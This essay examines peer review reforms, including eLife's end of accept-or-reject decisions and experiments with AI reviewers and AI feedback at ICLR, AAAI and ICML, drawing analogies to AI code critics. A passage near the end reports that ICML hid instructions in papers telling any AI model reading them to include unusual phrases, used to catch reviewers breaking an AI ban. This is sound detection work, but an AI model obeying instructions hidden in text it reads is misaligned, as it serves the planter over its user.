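Scientific publishing has long separated the people who criticise a paper from the people who decide what happens to it. Reviewers, usually researchers in the same field, make a recommendation, and at a journal an editor then accepts or rejects the paper. Large conferences have more layers. At ICML, a machine learning conference, reviewers advise an area chair, who makes a recommendation to more senior chairs (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*).

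Reviewers only advise the editor, but their advice can become binding on the authors. *A new twist on peer review* (Patterson and Schekman, 2018) describes the letter that the biology journal eLife sent authors, which combined the reviewers' comments and set out what the authors had to do to get their paper accepted. If a reviewer asked for another experiment and the editor put it in the letter, the authors had to run it, change the editor's mind or try another journal.

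### How well reviewers and editors judge papers

Card and DellaVigna found in 2020 that editors at four leading economics journals followed reviewers' recommendations quite closely, and that the recommendations predicted later citations well. Reviewers may therefore have more influence than their advisory role suggests, although an editor who follows a recommendation may have reached the same view independently.

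Reviewers often disagree about the same paper. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) report in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* that the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees independently judge some of the same papers in 2014, and about 25% of their decisions differed. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would disagree on 37.5% of them. At that acceptance rate, 25% disagreement would mean that each committee rejects half of the papers the other accepts.

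Reviewers also miss flaws. Kim and colleagues cite a conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted.

In 2015, Siler, Lee and Bero traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Papers with lower reviewer scores later received fewer citations, and papers that editors rejected without review were cited less than those rejected after review. This suggests that editors and reviewers could generally recognise papers that other researchers would find useful. But the journals rejected the 14 papers that became the most cited, 12 of them without review. Because the journals accepted only about 6% of submissions, a lottery accepting the same number would also have missed all 14 about 40% of the time, though one would hope that expert editors would do better than a lottery on the most influential papers.

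### eLife stops accepting and rejecting reviewed papers

In January 2023, eLife stopped making accept-or-reject decisions after review. It now publishes every paper it reviews, together with the reviews and a short assessment by the editor and reviewers. The assessment rates the importance of the findings and the strength of the evidence, the latter from "inadequate" to "exceptional". The authors can then revise the paper or declare it final. *Peer review without gatekeeping* (Eisen, Akhmanova and colleagues, 2022) announced the change and argued that public reviews convey what reviewers think far better than a yes or no can.

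The reform removed the binding verdict after review, but editors still decide which papers to review. In *From next year eLife is eliminating accept/reject decisions after peer review* (2023), a blog discussion of the plan, critics objected to this and to the fees that authors still pay. In the first year, editors sent 27.7% of submissions to reviewers, down from 31.4% the year before, according to eLife. In a 2018 trial in which the journal published everything it reviewed, editors also sent a smaller share of papers to review than in the regular process, Smith and Collings report in *Results From a Preprint Review Opt-in Review Process at eLife*. Editors seem to become choosier about what they send to review when they can't reject papers afterward. If a team lets its AI critic comment on changes but no longer block them, managers might likewise become stricter about which changes developers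 may propose.

eLife's editors believe that reviewing has become more constructive. Behrens, the editor-in-chief, told FQxI's *Rethinking Gatekeeping in Science* how stressful it had been to reject papers that reviewers called "basically okay, but it's a bit boring". Behrens, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *The first year of a new era*, write that discussions between editors and reviewers now focus on summarising a paper's strengths and weaknesses. In a survey with 325 responses, authors gave the reviews and assessments an average of 4.4 out of 5.

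This is weak evidence about the tone of the reviews. The authors had chosen a journal with the new system and knew that a bad review could not stop publication, and eLife gives no comparable score from before the reform. No known independent study has compared the wording of the reviews. Such a study could compare reviews from 2022 with reviews from 2023. Because eLife had already begun asking reviewers to write for the public in 2021, this would largely separate the effect of dropping the verdict from the effect of publicity.

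### Most authors still revise their papers

eLife no longer rejects papers after review, but most authors still revise them, so the threat of rejection is not the only reason authors revise. Adamson, in *The eLife Model*, followed 2,051 articles from their first reviewed version to their final one and found that only 3.6% of authors declared the paper final without revising it. The rating for strength of evidence rose for 43.8% of articles and fell for 2.4%.

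The weakest papers improved most often. Reviewers and editors initially rated the evidence in 516 articles as "inadequate" or "incomplete", and 397 of these received a better rating after revision. Adamson's figures imply that about 130 of the 516 still had one of those two ratings in their final version. A binding verdict might have mattered most for these papers, which make up about 6% of the total.

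The true rate of improvement may be lower, because Adamson left out papers that authors had not declared final by the end of 2025. If none of those improved, the share with a better rating would fall from 44% to about 35%. The people who gave the second rating had also usually requested the changes, so they may have been inclined to approve of them.

Authors were still under pressure to revise, because eLife had replaced a veto with a public rating. Colleagues and hiring committees can see a rating of "incomplete" beside the paper. The equivalent for the online shop would be to release every change but show customers the critic's verdict on it. eLife's results therefore do not show that developers would respond as diligently to comments that only their own team can read.

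### Submissions fall when the journal loses its impact factor

Submissions to eLife stayed relatively steady after it dropped the accept-or-reject verdict, and close to their level before the pandemic, as HKUST Library's *Changes to eLife’s Indexing Status* shows. They fell later, after a decision by Clarivate, the company that calculates impact factors. A journal's impact factor is based on how often other papers cite its recent articles, and many institutions use it to judge researchers.

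In October 2024, Clarivate paused its indexing of eLife. UKSG's *eLife won't get an impact factor, says Clarivate* (2024) reports that the company cited its policy on journals where publication is "decoupled from validation by peer review". Clarivate later agreed to index some of eLife's content, but without an impact factor.

| Period | Submissions per month | Share sent to reviewers |
|---|---|---|
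| February to December 2023, after the reform | 508 | 27% |
| 2024, indexing paused in October | 533 | 27% |
| 2025, no impact factor | 238 | 36% |

The table uses totals from Rodgers and Pattinson, who work for eLife. Submissions fell by 80% from China but by only 18% from the UK, which suggests that the impact factor mattered more than any dislike of the new process. Because the share of submissions sent to review rose, Rodgers and Pattinson infer that eLife mostly lost weaker ones. The share could also have risen because editors had fewer papers to choose from and lowered their standards, but the ratings of published papers changed little, which counts against this.

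The psychologist Dorothy Bishop (blogging as deevybee, 2024) argues in *I don't care about journal impact factors* that authors have more to fear from losing visibility when an index leaves out their work. However, more than 100 institutions, over 95% of those that answered eLife's enquiries, said they still consider eLife papers when they evaluate research.

The dispute shows that people outside the journal had relied on its decisions to accept or reject papers. Hiring committees used acceptance as a sign of quality, and a nuanced assessment takes longer to read. A software company could face a similar problem if its customers or auditors expect proof that every release passed a binding check.

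### What eLife's reform cannot show without a control group

eLife did not randomly assign papers to the old and new processes, so nobody knows what would have happened to the same papers under a binding verdict. Nearly all authors revised under the new rules, but most journals also require changes before they accept a paper. The 3.6% figure therefore shows that authors will revise without a veto, not that they revise as much as they would with one.

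The steady quality ratings also do not prove that the reform was harmless. Reviewers may judge each paper against others they have recently seen, so a gradual decline could leave the ratings unchanged. Editors also became more selective at the start, which could have hidden a drop in the quality of submissions. To separate these effects, a journal could randomly decide which reviewed papers face an accept-or-reject decision and tell reviewers and authors in advance. Independent experts could then compare the reviews and the final papers without knowing which rule had applied.

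### Optional AI feedback for reviewers at ICLR

AI conferences have run randomised experiments of this kind, though on AI assistance rather than on the verdict. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues tested a critic that checked reviews, rather than papers, for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the critic could send suggestions, which the reviewer was free to ignore. Only the reviewer and the conference's organisers could see them.

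The researchers randomly divided papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the reviews in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect, since about 16% of the eligible reviews received no feedback, mostly because the critic found nothing to improve. Across all eligible reviews, the increase was at least 13 percentage points.

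Reviewers adopted about 18% of the individual suggestions, a rate similar to the strictest measure of uptake for AI suggestions on code. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs, but these pairs came only from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions.

The feedback had no clear effect on decisions. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one eligible review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The data are compatible with effects ranging from almost no change to an increase of about 3 percentage points. A large effect was unlikely because the critic asked reviewers to explain their points better and did not suggest new ones.

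In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 of the reviewers and interviewed nine. One reviewer reported "some language changes, but not my decisions". Some of those who changed nothing found the suggestions redundant or too concerned with wording. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, just as experienced developers are less likely to act on AI comments. But 57% of respondents had revised a review, about twice the rate in the full experiment, so the survey probably attracted people who had engaged with the tool.

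### AI reviews without a vote at AAAI

The organisers of the AI conference AAAI-26 went further and had a critic review the papers themselves. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers in the full review phase received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The critic gave no score or recommendation, but the people deciding on the paper could read its review. Producing the reviews took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper.

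In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But respondents thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and gave too much weight to minor problems. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly.

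Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. One possible reason is that only the human reviewers could recommend rejection. People may find criticism easier to accept when it cannot get their paper rejected, so the AI critic might become less popular if it had a vote. This cannot be the whole explanation, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

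Only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Every paper received an AI review, so Biswas and colleagues could not compare decisions made with and without one. At a conference of this size, even a small share of changed opinions could affect many papers.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the critic on published papers into which another AI model had inserted 783 flaws. It found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a model that reviewed each paper from a single prompt. It caught 76% of the errors of correctness but only 45% of the flaws in how a paper presented its significance. The test did not measure how often the critic raised false objections, so these results cannot show whether it should be able to reject papers.

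### Two rules for reviewers' use of AI at ICML

At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues tested the effect of letting human reviewers use AI. One rule banned AI entirely. The other let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge a paper or draft the review. Among papers whose authors accepted either rule, the researchers randomly moved 10% to the ban.

| Outcome | AI banned (1,686 papers) | Limited AI use allowed (15,191 papers) |
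|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Reviews that a detector classed as written by people, in a sample | 58.8% | 37.0% |

Area chairs rated the reviews slightly higher when the rules allowed AI, but this may partly reflect the length of the reviews. A second comparison, between reviewers randomly assigned to the two rules, found almost no difference in scores or review quality.

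Many reviewers in the experiment broke the rule they were under. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted a use that it prohibited. If the detector's figures are right, the choice of rule changed whether reviewers used AI to help write their reviews in only about one case in five. If AI use changed acceptance rates by 5 percentage points, the two groups would then differ by about 1 point, which is too small for this experiment to detect reliably. The survey answers suggest a larger difference in AI use between the rules, which would make the lack of an effect more informative.

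ICML enforced the ban with a check that had very few false alarms. The organisers hid instructions in the papers that told any AI model reading them to include two unusual phrases in its output. A program searched the reviews for these phrases, and people verified each case. ICML caught 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers, and it rejected 497 of their submissions. The check flagged only about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, far below the share of reviewers who admitted using AI. The organisers could justify such a severe penalty because they expected almost no false accusations, even though the check missed most violations.

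### Should an AI review count towards the decision?

One reason to give AI reviews some weight is the shortage of human reviewers. AAAI received about twice as many submissions for 2026 as for 2025 and had to recruit more than 28,000 committee members. Human reviewers often disagree and miss errors, so even an imperfect AI critic could improve decisions. An AI critic can also apply the same standard to every paper, and some AAAI participants valued AI reviews as a safeguard against careless or malicious human ones.

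Opponents doubt that current models can judge what matters most about a paper. Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Position on LLM-Assisted Peer Review*, argue that AI should train reviewers and comment on their drafts instead of writing reviews, partly because inexperienced reviewers may copy its mistakes. Others object on principle, regardless of how good the models are. One ICML participant wrote that "peer review is the responsibility of peers, and not machines".

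Participants in both conferences also feared that authors would write papers to please AI. This risk grows if authors can consult the same critic beforehand. Before its 2026 deadline, ICML offered authors private feedback from a Google tool on about 4,500 papers, and kept that feedback separate from the review process. If the tool's assessments later counted toward acceptance decisions, authors could revise until it found no more problems, as developers can with a critic that blocks code.

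Researchers are divided even about AI reviews that only advise. When Kim and colleagues asked whether ICML should try fully automated reviews as an extra input, 54% supported some form of trial, 30% opposed it and 16% were unsure. Most supporters wanted to let authors choose whether to receive one.

A conference could limit a critic's authority to objections that people can check. The AAAI critic could run code to test mathematical claims, so it might supply a counterexample to a theorem, which an area chair could confirm before rejecting the paper. The critic's opinion that a result is unimportant would remain advice. An evidence gate for code uses the same principle, but in peer review it would cover less of what reviewers have to decide.

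### Wrongful rejections are hard to detect

If a critic wrongly blocks a change to the online shop's code, an engineer can run the code in a test environment and often find the mistake within minutes. Peer review has no comparable quick test, and researchers may need years to learn whether a paper's findings hold up or prove useful. Citations are a poor substitute because they partly depend on where the paper appears. Rejection by a leading journal can therefore reduce the citations that might have shown the decision was wrong.

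Authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, and disagreement among reviewers makes this worthwhile. If a sound paper has a 50% chance of acceptance at each of three journals that judge it independently, it has an 87.5% chance of acceptance by at least one. If all three journals follow the same critic and it gives the same verdict each time, the chance stays at 50%. A binding critic that many journals share could therefore do more harm than its false-alarm rate at any one journal suggests.

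Publishing papers despite poor reviews lets researchers study reviewers' mistakes. Other scientists can try to replicate the roughly 130 eLife articles whose evidence was still rated weak in the final version, and compare the results with those for better-rated articles. A journal that rejects such papers has to trace them elsewhere to make the same comparison, and some are never published.
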